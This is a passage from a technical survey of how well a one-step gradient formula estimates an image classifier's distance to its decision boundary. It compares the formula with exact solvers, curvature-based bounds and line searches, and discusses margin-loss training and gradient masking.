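The solvers almost always reached the same point, though for fewer than 5% of the images the interior-point solvers found a closer one. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary report the same agreement in *Auditing and Debugging Deep Learning Models via Decision Boundaries* (2020), on three datasets with social themes, such as credit applications.

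Agreement between solvers is good evidence, but not proof, that they have found the nearest boundary point. Each search naturally starts from the image, so they could all miss the same closer point. The computed distances are therefore upper bounds on d(x).

### What the comparison showed

For images less than 0.01 from the boundary, the one-step estimate was about half the computed distance. For images farther away, it underestimated the distance, sometimes by a factor of 20 or more. Most of the interesting cases are in the second group, including two images that Yousefzadeh and O'Leary discuss individually, which are 0.178 and 2.14 from the boundary.

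The gradient-line distance is how far an image must move in the direction of the one-step move before the two classes tie. It was on average 1.06 times the computed distance. Finding it takes little more computation than the formula, because the search is along a single line. For 7% of the images, the line left the set of valid images before it reached the boundary.

The angle between the one-step direction and the direction to the nearest boundary point tended to grow with distance, and even the smallest angles rose roughly linearly. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary conclude that the direction is unreliable. This is compatible with the figure of 1.06, because a moderate error in direction adds little length. If the boundary is flat, moving at an angle θ to the shortest path multiplies the distance by 1/cos θ, which is 1.015 at 10 degrees, 1.06 at 20 degrees and 1.31 at 40 degrees. An angle of 20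 degrees matters more to someone who uses the direction to explain which features drive a decision.

A different kind of search also found roughly the right direction but the wrong distance. For the image 0.178 from the boundary, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary minimized the training loss for the other class while allowing an L2 change of up to 0.5. The resulting point was 0.494 from the image, nearly three times the distance to the boundary, although its direction was only 12.7 degrees off. The straight line from the image to that point crossed the boundary much earlier.

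### Why the length can be so wrong

As in the one-input ReLU examples, the error in length comes from using the slope at x instead of the average slope along the gradient line from x to the boundary. If the estimate is one twentieth of t(x), the average slope is one twentieth of the slope at x.

Gentle, steady curvature cannot produce a factor-of-20 difference. If the slope declines at a constant rate and is still positive at the boundary, its average is at least half its initial value, so the computed distance is at most twice the estimate. For a larger difference like this one, the slope must drop sharply soon after the line leaves the image, or the gap must widen again along part of the line.

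A single erf unit can cause such a collapse. Take one input with the score gap

$$F(x) = 2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{erf}(10x) - \tfrac{1}{2}x,$$

which reaches zero at x = 3. At x = 0 the erf unit is on the steepest part of its curve. The slope is 6.14 and the estimate is 0.33, about nine times too short. By x = 0.2 the unit has almost levelled off, and most of the gap then has to close at a slope of about ½.

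The same unit can also make the estimate too long. At x = −1 it is on its lower flat part, so the gap of 3 appears to close at a slope of only ½, which gives an estimate of 6. The true distance is 4. Saturating units therefore don't necessarily make the estimate too short. They would if many images lay where some units were on a steep part of their curves, but Yousefzadeh and O'Leary did not examine individual units.

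They attribute the failure of linear approximation to the complicated shape of the decision regions. The boundaries they computed are curved, since the softmax scores often strayed far from ½ on the straight line between two boundary points, and a flat boundary would have kept them at ½. But linear approximation can fail even without a curved boundary. In the one-input example, the boundary is a single point, and the whole error arises because the gap does not shrink at a constant rate on the way to that point.

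### The factor of 2 near the boundary

The result for the closest images is harder to explain. For a smooth network, the estimate is normally almost exact near the boundary, but for images less than 0.01 away it was half the distance. Either the slope changes drastically within that distance, or the calculation contained a mistaken factor of 2.

Such a factor could easily arise by mistake. With two classes, the gap can be written as p − ½ or as the difference between the two probabilities, which is twice as large. Dividing the first by the gradient of the second gives half the right answer near the boundary. This is only a possibility, because Yousefzadeh and O'Leary don't write out the expression they evaluated. They also say, in describing their plot of the two distances, that the estimate is significantly too short except for images closer than 0.01 to the boundary.

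They also do not state whether they put logits or softmax outputs into the formula. Softmax cannot explain the shortfall, because by the sinh relation it only makes a consistently computed two-class estimate larger. Accounting for a stray factor of 2 would reduce the largest shortfalls from about 20 to about 10, which is still a large error.

### How far the result carries

These results come from one network with modest accuracy, an unusual activation function and compressed inputs. The computed boundary points may not be the nearest. If the solvers missed closer points, the formula's shortfall is smaller than it looks and the gradient line is worse than 1.06. But solver error alone could explain a factor of 20 only if the computed distances were 20 times too long.

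Geiger, Jacot and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning*, got a more favourable result with ReLU networks. The networks classified handwritten digits as odd or even from ten numbers summarizing each image. The researchers compared a single network with the average of many networks trained from different random starts. A test image that the two classify differently lies between their boundaries. The researchers estimated the distance between the boundaries there by dividing the difference in outputs by the norm of the gradient. Direct measurements supported the estimate, which became more accurate as the networks grew.

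That result is consistent with the shortfalls on the erf network, because it concerns images close to a boundary, where a first-order estimate works best. It suggests that the formula isn't necessarily less accurate on large networks than on small ones.

### Small ReLU networks with exact distances

For a small enough ReLU network, a solver can find the true distance and prove that no shorter change exists. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, do this by describing every ReLU unit with linear constraints and an on/off variable. If the incoming value z lies between a negative limit l and a positive limit u, the output y satisfies

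$$y \ge 0,\quad y \ge z,\quad y \le u a,\quad y \le z - l(1-a),\quad a \in \{0,1\}.$$

Setting a = 0 forces y = 0, and setting a = 1 forces y = z. The solver then looks for the smallest change to the input that satisfies these constraints and changes the label. A unit that cannot switch within the range considered needs no on/off variable, which greatly reduces the computation.

Marro and Lombardi used the solver that Tjeng and colleagues released. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) used a different one, Reluplex, which decides whether any change below a given size alters the label. They ran it repeatedly, halving the range of possible distances each time, until the range was at most 0.001 wide. GeoCert, the region-by-region search in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*, also returns exact distances.

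None of the four studies tests the one-step formula. They compare exact distances with iterative searches, a search along one fixed direction, or guaranteed lower bounds.

| Study | Networks | Method tested | Result against the exact distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | MNIST, under 100 hidden units, 20,000 weights | Carlini–Wagner attack (iterative), L-infinity | about 12% too long |
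| Tjeng and colleagues | small MNIST networks | best of several lower bounds, L-infinity | less than half |
| *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* | MNIST 1s and 7s, 40 and 70 hidden units | Fast-Lip lower bound, L-infinity | 29% too short |
| same | same | Fast-Lip lower bound, L2 | 17% to 18% too short |
| Marro and Lombardi | MNIST, 2,674 to 79,510 weights | DeepFool (iterative), L-infinity | 22% too long |
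| same | same | one gradient-sign direction, L-infinity | 44% too long |
| same | CIFAR-10, 1,922 to 18,234 weights | DeepFool (iterative), L-infinity | 6% too long |
| same | same | one gradient-sign direction, L-infinity | 32% too long |

*Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* gives a condition that proves the estimate correct for some inputs. This is the closest thing to an exact test of the formula itself, but it cannot be used to measure the error for other inputs.

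### What the lower bounds imply for the formula

The Fast-Lip results do limit how far the one-step estimate can fall short. Fast-Lip comes from *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* and uses almost the same ratio as the one-step estimate. Instead of the gradient norm at x, it divides by a number L_k that is at least as large as the gradient norm anywhere in a neighbourhood of x. The larger denominator makes the result a guaranteed lower bound, and it also gives

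$$\min_k \frac{F_k(x)}{L_k} \;\le\; \min_k \frac{F_k(x)}{\|\nabla F_k(x)\|_*} = \hat d(x).$$

The one-step estimate is therefore never smaller than the Fast-Lip bound. On the network with 70 hidden units, the bound averaged 0.136 in L-infinity over 128 images and the exact distance averaged 0.191, so the average one-step estimate must have been at least 71% of the average exact distance. In L2 it must have been at least 83%. Results were similar for the network with 40 hidden units.

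A typical shortfall of 20, as on some images in the erf network, is therefore impossible on these two networks. The inequality sets no upper limit on the estimate, so it could still have been much too long. The networks were also simpler than most, because they had only two classes and were trained with a penalty on large weights.

### What the searches show about the gradient at the input

Of the tested methods, the gradient-sign attack is the closest to a gradient-line search in L-infinity. It moves every pixel by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of the loss gradient at the original image, and Marro and Lombardi searched for the smallest amount that changed the label. The resulting distances were 32% to 44% too long, compared with 6% for the gradient line on the erf network, though the two figures use different norms. With ten classes, the loss gradient also combines the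 effects of several rival classes, whereas the one-step move targets one.

Even so, using the gradient at the image worked much better than adding random noise. When Marro and Lombardi added noise instead, the distances were about five times the exact ones on MNIST and thirteen times on CIFAR-10.

The gradient at the image sometimes points away from the nearest boundary point. Carlini and colleagues found many cases in which the exact distance was 30% or 40% shorter than the one their iterative attack had found. In the most extreme cases, they found that gradient descent started by moving away from the nearest boundary point and ended at a farther one. A small initial step towards the nearest point was enough to make the search succeed, but random initial steps did not help much. The one-step estimate depends entirely on the first gradient, so it cannot correct for a bad initial direction.

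The searches also become less reliable at larger distances. Tjeng and colleagues compared projected gradient descent with their exact solver on networks that shared an architecture but were trained to resist changes of different sizes. With an L-infinity limit of 0.1, the attack caused errors on 4.11% of test images, while the solver found that the exact figure was 4.38%. With a limit of 0.4, the figures were 39.22% for the attack and 48.98% for the solver.

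On small ReLU networks, good iterative searches overshoot by some tens of percent. Even DeepFool's distances on much larger networks were only about two to four times those of better attacks. If the solvers Yousefzadeh and O'Leary used in the erf experiment had errors of this size, most of the largest shortfalls would remain.

### Why exact tests may flatter the approximations

On the small CIFAR-10 networks, DeepFool was the most accurate single attack in Marro and Lombardi's pool, overestimating the distance by only 6%. On a much larger CIFAR-10 network, SuperDeepFool found L2 changes about a third as long as DeepFool's. The comparison is rough because the two results use different norms, but a method that is nearly exact on a network with a few thousand weights can be poor on one with millions.

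The exact results also leave out hard cases. Reluplex finished only 38 of 90 L-infinity searches on the ordinarily trained network that Carlini and colleagues used. The attack's average distance was 0.042 on those 38 and 0.063 on all 90, so the solved cases had closer boundaries. Marro and Lombardi excluded the cases their solver could not settle, 12% on MNIST and 16% on CIFAR-10, after spending about 45,000 processor-core hours.

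The time a check takes depends more on how many units might switch than on the total number of units. Tjeng and colleagues checked two networks with the same 4,804 ReLU units for changes of up to 0.1. In one, about 121 units per image might switch, and the check took 3.5 seconds on average. In the other, 546 might switch, and it took 136 seconds. They also checked a network with more than 100,000 units, but only for whether a change of fixed size could alter the label, which is easier than finding the distance.

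Testing the formula directly on small ReLU networks would now take little computation. Marro and Lombardi published their exact and approximate results as a dataset called UG100, which covers about 4,500 images and nine trained networks for each of the two image sets. The true distances, which take the most computation, are already available, and the one-step estimate would need only one gradient per rival class for each image.

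## Searching along the gradient, with a bound on the error

If a network's gradient can't change quickly, the score gap and gradient at x are enough to give upper and lower bounds on the distance from x to the decision boundary. The same bounds apply to the distance to the boundary measured along the gradient line.

### What smoothness guarantees

Let F be the score gap between two classes at x, and let g be the L2 norm of its gradient there. Suppose the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance, as in the argument for DeepFool's convergence. Then, after a move of length r from x, the gap differs from its linear approximation by at most Lr²/2.

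The gap closes fastest if the move goes straight against the gradient and the slope steepens as quickly as L allows. Even then, at least F − gr − Lr²/2 of the gap remains. The boundary cannot be closer than the distance at which this reaches zero:

$$d(x) \ge \frac{\sqrt{g^2+2LF}-g}{L}.$$

For an upper limit, again move straight against the gradient, but let the slope flatten as quickly as L allows. At most F − gr + Lr²/2 of the gap remains. If g² is at least 2LF, this also reaches zero, and the line must have met the boundary by then:

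$$d(x) \le t(x) \le \frac{g-\sqrt{g^2-2LF}}{L}.$$

With F = 1, g = 2 and L = 1, the one-step estimate is 0.5, and the true distance lies between 0.449 and 0.586. With several rival classes, each rival has its own lower and upper limits, and the distance to the decision boundary lies between the smallest lower limit and the smallest upper limit.

No formula that uses only F, g and L can narrow this range. The one-input gaps 1 − 2x − x²/2 and 1 − 2x + x²/2 have the same value and slope at x = 0, but their nearest boundary points are 0.449 and 0.586 away. *The Signed Geometry of One-Shot Recourse* (Yueksel, 2026) uses such a pair to prove that any rule based on the value and gradient alone falls short on one function or overshoots on the other.

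### The number that governs the error

Dividing both limits by the estimate F/g gives expressions that depend only on LF/g², which is 0.25 in the example. The one-step move has length F/g, so the gradient can change by at most LF/g during the move. LF/g² is this maximum change as a fraction of g, the gradient's size at x.

| LF/g² | Lower limit ÷ estimate | Upper limit ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 1.005 |
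| 0.1 | 0.95 | 1.06 |
| 0.25 | 0.90 | 1.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.73 | none |
| 10 | 0.36 | none |

When LF/g² is small, the relative error is at most about half that ratio. This is why the estimate is accurate near the boundary, where F goes to zero but g usually does not. When the ratio is above ½, the error has no upper limit, because the gap may stop shrinking before it reaches zero. For example, the estimated distance for the one-input gap 1 − x + x² is 1 at x = 0, even though the gap is never zero.

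The lower limit always applies, even where the estimate breaks down. For the circular boundary of radius 2, with the gap 4 − ‖x‖² inside the circle, L is 2:

| Distance from the centre | LF/g² | Estimate | Lower limit | Upper limit | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | undefined | 2 | none | 2 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | none | 1 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 1.5 | 1.29 | 2 | 2 |

The estimate is the same at the last two points, but the true distance equals the lower limit at one and the upper limit at the other.

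The threshold of ½ also appears in Kantorovich's theorem on Newton's method. *A condition number analysis of an algorithm for solving a system* (2007) states the theorem for systems with as many equations as unknowns. The theorem guarantees a solution within a radius that has the same form as the upper limit above. *Solving underdetermined nonlinear equations by Newton-like method* (Polyak and Tremba, 2017) covers systems with fewer equations than unknowns, which include the search for a boundary point. Its result guarantees a solution within twice the one-step estimate if LF/g² is below ¼. For a single equation, the upper limit above reduces this distance to 1.17 times the estimate.

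### Which way the estimate errs

The sign of the curvature along the gradient line decides whether the one-step move stops short or goes too far. Let c be the second derivative of the gap along that line at x. If c is positive, the gap closes more and more slowly and the move stops short. If c is negative, the move goes past the boundary. For short moves,

$$t(x) - \hat d(x) \approx \frac{c\,\hat d(x)^2}{2g}.$$

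Yueksel derives this for recourse, which means advising people what to change after an automated decision goes against them. If the move stops short of the boundary, the person is still rejected. On 80 small networks with smooth activations, the sign of the curvature at x correctly predicted whether the move would reach the boundary for 94.7% of 24,189 test points. The rule did not hold for a ResNet-18 trained on photographs of faces, where the share of moves that reached the boundary differed by 35 percentage points from the share predicted from the curvature.

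Running the network once more, at the end of the one-step move, gives a better correction. Write F₁ for the gap at that point, with a negative value if the move has crossed the boundary. A quadratic through the known values and slope reaches zero at

$$t(x) \approx \frac{2\,\hat d(x)}{1+\sqrt{1-4F_1/F}}.$$

On the parabola y = x², the one-step move from (1, 3) changes the gap from 2 to −0.64, and the formula gives a distance of 0.713. From (2, 0), the gap changes from 4 to 0.886, and the formula gives 1.450. Both results equal the exact distance to the parabola along the gradient line, because the gap is quadratic. If the gap after the move, F₁, is more than a quarter of the starting gap, F, the fitted quadratic never reaches zero and the formula has no real solution.

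On the 80 small networks, Yueksel added a safety margin to this correction, calibrated so that about 95% of moves would reach the boundary. The average overshoot was 0.0016. A correction based on the curvature at x overshot by 0.025 with a similar success rate, and computing the curvature takes more work than running the network once.

### Where L comes from

The limits are guaranteed only if L is a guaranteed bound on the curvature. *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (Singla and Feizi, 2020) computes such an L for networks with smooth activations by combining the norms of their weight matrices. This L holds for every input, but it becomes very loose as layers are added. For sigmoid networks trained in the ordinary way on MNIST, the average guaranteed distance was 0.485 with two layers and only 0.0045 with four. Penalizing the curvature bound during training raised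 these distances to 0.85 and 1.05.

The method can also prove that a boundary point is the nearest one. It minimizes half the squared distance from x plus a multiple of the gap. If the multiple is small enough, the distance term outweighs any curvature in the gap and the problem is convex, so a solver can find the global minimum. If that minimum lies on the boundary, no boundary point is closer. On networks trained with a curvature penalty, the method proved the exact distance to the boundary with the runner-up class for 44% of MNIST test images when the network had two layers, 23% when it had three and 20% when it had four. Without the penalty, the share was at most 2.2%.

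The derivation only compares the gradient at x with gradients at other points, so L need not bound the change in gradient between every pair of points. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) uses this smaller, "anchored" constant. The resulting lower limit can be larger than a Fast-Lip-style bound, which divides F by a number Λ at least as large as any nearby gradient norm. Substituting F/Λ for r in the derivation shows that this happens when LF is less than 2Λ(Λ − g).

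L can also be estimated from second derivatives at random points near x, as in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), which proves the lower limit for general norms. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network with smooth activations, the estimated lower limit for a randomly chosen target class averaged 0.036, while an attack needed an average change of 0.264. The true distance could be anywhere between the two. For some images it could be below the estimated limit, because random points can miss where the curvature is greatest.

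### When the gradient jumps

Like DeepFool's convergence argument, these limits do not cover a path that crosses between linear regions of a ReLU network, because the gradient jumps there and L would have to be infinite. Papers sometimes overlook this. *Adversarial LassoNet* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the gradient changes at a limited rate and argues that ReLU networks satisfy the assumption. But a Lipschitz activation function limits how fast the output changes, not how fast the gradient changes.

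Second derivatives at x cannot reveal these jumps, so *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) measures how much the gradient changes over a finite step. Its bounds on the distance have a similar form to the limits above, but it derives them by assuming that the loss is quadratic near x.

Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, avoid derivatives of the gradient altogether. They define ω(ε) as the largest amount by which the linear approximation can underestimate the loss over all changes of size up to ε. With the gap in place of their loss, which is minus the gap, no change smaller than ε can alter the label if

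$$\frac{F-\omega(\varepsilon)}{\|\nabla F(x)\|_*} \ge \varepsilon.$$

This holds in any norm and doesn't require a smooth network. If the network is smooth, ω(ε) is at most Lε²/2, and solving for the largest ε gives the lower limit again.

If a ReLU network's gradient never differs from its gradient at x by more than J, then ω(ε) is at most Jε, and the guaranteed distance becomes F/(g + J). The relative error does not shrink as x approaches the boundary unless J shrinks too.

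In practice, ω has to be estimated. Finlay and Oberman sample the error over many images and fit an extreme-value distribution to the largest values, but they report that the resulting bound fails on some test images. On one CIFAR-10 network trained to have small gradients, the bound implied an error rate of at most 55.3% for L-infinity changes of up to 8/255, but attacks produced an error rate of 58.7%. In L2, the average lower bound on the distance was, as it should be, smaller than the average distance found by the best attacks. The averages were 0.50 and 0.55 for an ordinarily trained ImageNet network, and 0.50 and 0.81 for a CIFAR-10 network trained with the gradient penalty.

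### Two ways to search the line

In *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2022) keep the direction of the one-step move and search along that line for the boundary, instead of correcting the move's length. With two classes, switching from logits to probabilities changes neither the line nor the boundary, so the search avoids the sinh error.

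For more than two classes, they propose two strategies:

- **Closest boundary** takes the gradient of the gap for each rival, searches along each line until that rival ties with the predicted class, and keeps the shortest distance.
- **Fast outer boundary** uses the gap between the predicted class and whichever rival currently scores highest. It computes one gradient and searches one line, which saves a lot of work when there are many classes.

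The closest-boundary strategy searches in more directions, but each search checks for a tie with only one rival class. The fast strategy searches only along the runner-up's gradient but stops at a tie with any rival, so either strategy can find the shorter distance.

Both need a root-finding method. Bisection starts with an interval whose far end has the wrong label. To avoid finding a distant crossing, Brau and colleagues first halve the interval's length up to a fixed number of times and keep the shortest version whose far end still has the wrong label. They then test the midpoint, keep the half that contains a crossing, and repeat. Newton's method can be applied along the line in its standard one-variable form.

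Neither method is guaranteed to find the first crossing. Bisection can miss a narrow strip of another class, and Newton's method can jump over one. In either case, the computed distance is longer than the distance to the first crossing.

### The roles of angle and thickness

The main theorem of Brau and colleagues limits how far t(x) can exceed the true distance. For any angle α below 45 degrees, there is a distance σ such that every x within σ of the boundary satisfies

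$$d(x) \le t(x) \le 2\cos(\alpha)\,d(x).$$

Let p be the boundary point nearest to x, at distance d. The proof needs two conditions:

1. The gradient at x makes an angle of at most α with the gradient at p, so the search goes in nearly the right direction.
2. Within distance d of p, the boundary stays within βd of the flat plane that touches it at p. The number β measures the boundary's thickness.

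The boundary near p then lies inside a flat slab. The far side of the slab is a perpendicular distance of (1 + β)d from x, so the line reaches it after a length of at most (1 + β)d/cos α. If β is at most cos 2α, the line leaves the slab while still within distance d of p. The slab contains all of the boundary within that distance, so the label must have changed by the time the line leaves the slab.

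Brau and colleagues set β to its largest allowed value, cos 2α, which makes the limit 2cos(α)d. The factor 2cos(α) falls from 2 at zero degrees to √2 near 45 degrees, because a larger permitted angle requires a flatter boundary.

The same proof gives a much smaller factor if both conditions are stricter. With an angle α of 10 degrees and a thickness β of 0.05, the factor (1 + β)/cos α is 1.07, close to the average ratio of 1.06 on the network with erf units.

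The factor of 1.461 comes from choosing the α that gives the widest guaranteed range. Brau and colleagues derive a minimum σ for each condition from the gradient and the second derivatives, and these two minimums are equal when α is about 43 degrees and β is about 0.07. The guaranteed σ is then 0.135 times the smallest gradient norm near the boundary divided by the largest curvature there. The limits derived from L guarantee the same factor about twice as far out, for every x within 0.29g/L of the boundary, provided that L holds throughout the area around x.

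The theorem assumes that the gap has derivatives of every order, that its gradient is never zero on the boundary, and that the boundary does not extend to infinity. ReLU units and max-pooling layers break the first assumption. So does the fast outer boundary strategy, because its gap has a kink wherever the highest-scoring rival changes.

Brau and colleagues argue that a smooth function can replace the network in practice. However, replacing ReLU(x) with ln(1 + e^{kx})/k gives a curvature of k/4 at the bend. The guaranteed range therefore shrinks as the smooth function matches the network more closely, so the range for a ReLU network has to be measured.

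### Distances on four networks

Brau and colleagues tested both strategies on small LeNet networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a ResNet-32 for CIFAR-10 and a compact network for German traffic signs. They computed a reference distance with a penalty method, which minimizes the size of the change plus c times any remaining gap. They ran up to 10,000 steps for each value of c and adjusted c by 12 bisections. The table gives average L2 distances, which are not comparable between datasets because the images differ in size and scaling.

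| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest boundary, bisection | 1.645 | 0.740 | 1.093 | 3.665 |
| Closest boundary, Newton | 1.645 | 0.740 | 1.080 | 3.665 |
| Fast outer boundary, bisection | 1.804 | 0.831 | 1.088 | 4.885 |
| Fast outer boundary, Newton | 1.801 | 0.814 | 1.064 | 3.979 |
| DeepFool | 1.707 | 0.549 | 0.723 | 3.137 |
| Penalty-method reference | 1.325 | 0.416 | 0.493 | 2.620 |

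The distances found by the closest-boundary search with bisection exceeded the reference by 24% on MNIST, 40% on traffic signs, 78% on Fashion-MNIST and 122% on CIFAR-10. Those found by DeepFool, which corrects its direction after every move, exceeded it by 20% to 47%.

Brau and colleagues conclude that DeepFool gives lower distances than their strategies, which is clearly true on three of the four datasets. On MNIST, however, DeepFool's average of 1.707 is lower than the fast strategy's but higher than the closest-boundary search's 1.645. The line search was accurate for images near the boundary and less accurate farther away, as one would expect of a method that never changes direction.

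The traffic-sign results also show that the root-finding method matters. Both versions of the fast strategy search along the same lines, but bisection averaged 4.885 and Newton's method 3.979, so bisection must have missed the first crossing for some images.

### How far the factor of 1.461 held

To measure the range, Brau and colleagues searched a random 60% of each test set for images whose gradient-line distance was more than 1.461 times the reference, and took the one closest to the boundary. Every image closer to the boundary than that one satisfied the bound. The table gives the results of the closest-boundary search with bisection for factors of 1.461 and 2.

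| Factor | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.461 | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.87 |

For the factor of 1.461, these ranges are between a fifth and a half of the average reference distance, so the bound does not apply to many of the images. With Newton's method, the range fell to 0.02 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.01 on CIFAR-10, probably because the method sometimes found a later crossing of the boundary instead of the first.

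An MNIST image with t(x) = 0.5 is at most 0.5 from the boundary, which is within the range of 0.59. If the bound holds for that image, no change smaller than 0.5/1.461, or about 0.34, can alter its label.

Brau and colleagues checked this with four attacks, each limited to changes of size t(x)/1.461. On MNIST and the traffic signs, no attack succeeded on an image within the measured range. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, they report one failure of the bound on each. A range based on the worst image in a sample can only shrink as the sample grows, so occasional failures are to be expected.

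The reference distance also comes from a search, so it can overestimate the true distance and make the gradient-line distance look more accurate than it is. An image that violates the bound can then appear to satisfy it, so the true ranges may be shorter than 0.59 on MNIST and 0.13 on CIFAR-10.

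## The estimate as a training loss and as a predictor of generalization

The one-step estimate needs no search, so researchers can compute it for every training image at every step of training. They can use a loss function that increases the estimate to try to move the decision boundary away from the training images. The estimates may also indicate how well a trained network will classify new images.

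Elsayed and colleagues published a loss of this kind in 2018, and several later methods build on it. Matyasko and Chau had trained networks with a similar linearization a year earlier. Elsayed and colleagues call the earlier results, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, promising.

### The loss at the input layer

During training the correct class y is known, so it takes the place of the predicted class. For each rival k, the signed one-step estimate is

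$$m_k(x) = \frac{f_y(x)-f_k(x)}{\epsilon+\|\nabla f_y(x)-\nabla f_k(x)\|_*},$$

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The estimate is negative if the rival outscores the correct class. The loss for this rival is

$$\max(0,\;\gamma - m_k(x)),$$

where γ is the target distance. With a target of 1, an image 0.4 units inside the correct side of the linearized boundary has a loss of 0.6, and an image 0.4 units on the wrong side has a loss of 1.4. Beyond the target distance the loss is zero.

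The training loss for an image is either the sum of its rivals' losses or the largest of them. The rival with the smallest m_k has the largest loss, and if the image is correctly classified, that rival also sets the one-step estimate. Elsayed and colleagues used all nine rivals on MNIST and CIFAR-10, taking the largest loss on MNIST and the sum on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet they used only the highest-scoring rival because adding more took longer and didn't help. That rival may not be the nearest one.

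The loss works with any L_p norm. On MNIST, the L-infinity version resisted attacks best, as expected, since the attacks limited the L-infinity norm of the perturbation. Elsayed and colleagues also added a small amount of ordinary cross-entropy loss to speed up training, and capped the loss to keep it stable when the denominator was small.

### What freezing the denominator does

Training requires the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's weights. This loss already contains a derivative with respect to the input, so computing its gradient exactly requires mixed second derivatives. Elsayed and colleagues avoided them by treating the denominator as a constant during backpropagation and recomputing it on the next forward pass. On MNIST, the exact calculation used much more GPU memory and gave almost the same accuracy. Even with this approximation, training took 20% to 60% longer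 than with cross-entropy.

The shortcut does change what the training optimizes, and a linear classifier shows how. With two classes and the L2 norm, the exact derivative of the distance with respect to w is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w}\,\frac{w\cdot x+b}{\|w\|_2} = \frac{x}{\|w\|_2}-\frac{(w\cdot x+b)\,w}{\|w\|_2^3} = \frac{x^*}{\|w\|_2},$$

where x* is the boundary point nearest to x. With a frozen denominator, only the first term, x/‖w‖₂, is left. The update then depends on the training image where it should depend on the boundary point. As a result, it rewards multiplying w and b by the same factor, which enlarges the gap but leaves the distance unchanged.

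When the boundary is curved, a change to the weights that raises the gap at x* by a small amount similarly moves the boundary there away from x by that amount divided by ‖∇F(x*)‖. Raising the gap at x may not move the boundary at all. *MMA Training* (2018) proves that, under smoothness assumptions, the gradient of the true distance with respect to the weights is proportional to the gradient of a loss at the shortest successful perturbation. Its method therefore searches for that perturbation and lowers the loss there.

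### How the estimate can rise while the boundary stays put

Using softmax probabilities instead of logits inflates the estimate for confident inputs, because softmax flattens the score without moving the boundary. A network trained to raise the estimate can learn to produce the same effect by flattening its logits around the training images. If the gradient falls to zero, the estimate is infinite, as in the ReLU example where both units are off.

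If the denominator is frozen during backpropagation, training no longer directly favors a smaller gradient. But it can still raise the estimate through the numerator while barely moving the boundary. Suppose the input is one-dimensional and the gap is 1 − x, with a training point at 0 and the boundary at 1. Adding a narrow hill, exp(−25x²), to the gap doubles it at the training point and leaves the slope there unchanged. The estimate rises from 1 to 2, but the boundary moves by only about 10⁻¹¹.

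Both problems are related to gradient masking. *Enhancing Resilience of Deep Learning Networks by Means of Transferable Adversaries* (2020) describes gradient masking as damage to the gradient that makes attacks fail while the decision boundaries stay roughly the same.

Elsayed and colleagues set the target distance γ high enough to allow such effects, at 200 or 1,000 on MNIST and between 5,000 and 20,000 on CIFAR-10. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, two MNIST images can be at most 784 apart even in L1, and two CIFAR-10 images at most 3,072. When the target exceeds these limits, training keeps pushing the estimate up long after it has passed any useful distance.

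### Checking with a search that reaches the boundary

Comparing the estimate with a search on the same images can reveal flattening. If the search reaches the boundary at a shorter distance than the estimate, the estimate is too long for that image. Comparing networks trained with and without the loss can show whether the loss is responsible. If the estimate is larger in the network trained with the loss but the search distance isn't, the loss has changed the score without moving the boundary.

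The search should not depend too heavily on the gradient at x, since a flattened gradient can also mislead the search. It helps to start from several random points near x and to add an attack that uses only the network's outputs.

Elsayed and colleagues did not make this comparison. They tracked the estimate itself, which averaged about 100 on CIFAR-10 test images with their loss and about 70 with cross-entropy. They tested robustness with the fast gradient sign method and its iterative version, which both follow the gradient of the training loss. The table gives accuracy under attacks of size 0.1. In the transfer attack, the altered images came from a separate network trained with cross-entropy.

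| Test | Cross-entropy | Margin loss |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, transfer attack | 67% | 90% |
| ImageNet, direct single-step attack | 33% | 44% |
| ImageNet, transfer attack | not given | 59% |

On CIFAR-10, the gain against a transfer attack of the same size was about 14%. Accuracy on unaltered images was about the same for both losses. On MNIST, Elsayed and colleagues found that networks trained with the loss at the input alone resisted attacks better than networks trained with cross-entropy, but worse than networks trained with the loss at every layer.

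These gains were respectable in 2018, but the direct attack was weak. An undefended ImageNet network kept 33% accuracy against it, even though DeepFool had already changed labels on such networks with tiny perturbations. Part of the gain could also have come from a flatter score, which weakens the gradient that the attack follows.

The transfer results are better evidence of a real change, because those altered images don't depend on the defended network's gradient. The direct attack on ImageNet also did more damage than the transfer attack, which would be surprising if the gradient had become useless. So the loss probably moved some of the boundary, but by an unknown amount.

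More recent methods train on boundary points instead. DyART, the method in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, uses FAB to find a nearby boundary point for each correctly classified training image. If the distance R to that point is below the target, the loss is exp(−αR)/α, where α is a constant, so the images closest to the boundary count most. DyART also uses a formula for how R changes with the network's weights, so it does not need to freeze anything.

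In *Does simple trump complex?*, Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025) try to separate the contributions of these parts. They start with the loss of Elsayed and colleagues at the input layer of a VGG-16 network for CIFAR-10, then add features of DyART one at a time, such as an initial period of ordinary training and the exponential loss. They test the networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that includes FAB and the gradient-free Square attack. A flattened score is therefore much less likely to make a network look robust than it was with the attacks of 2018.

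### Dropping the gradient altogether

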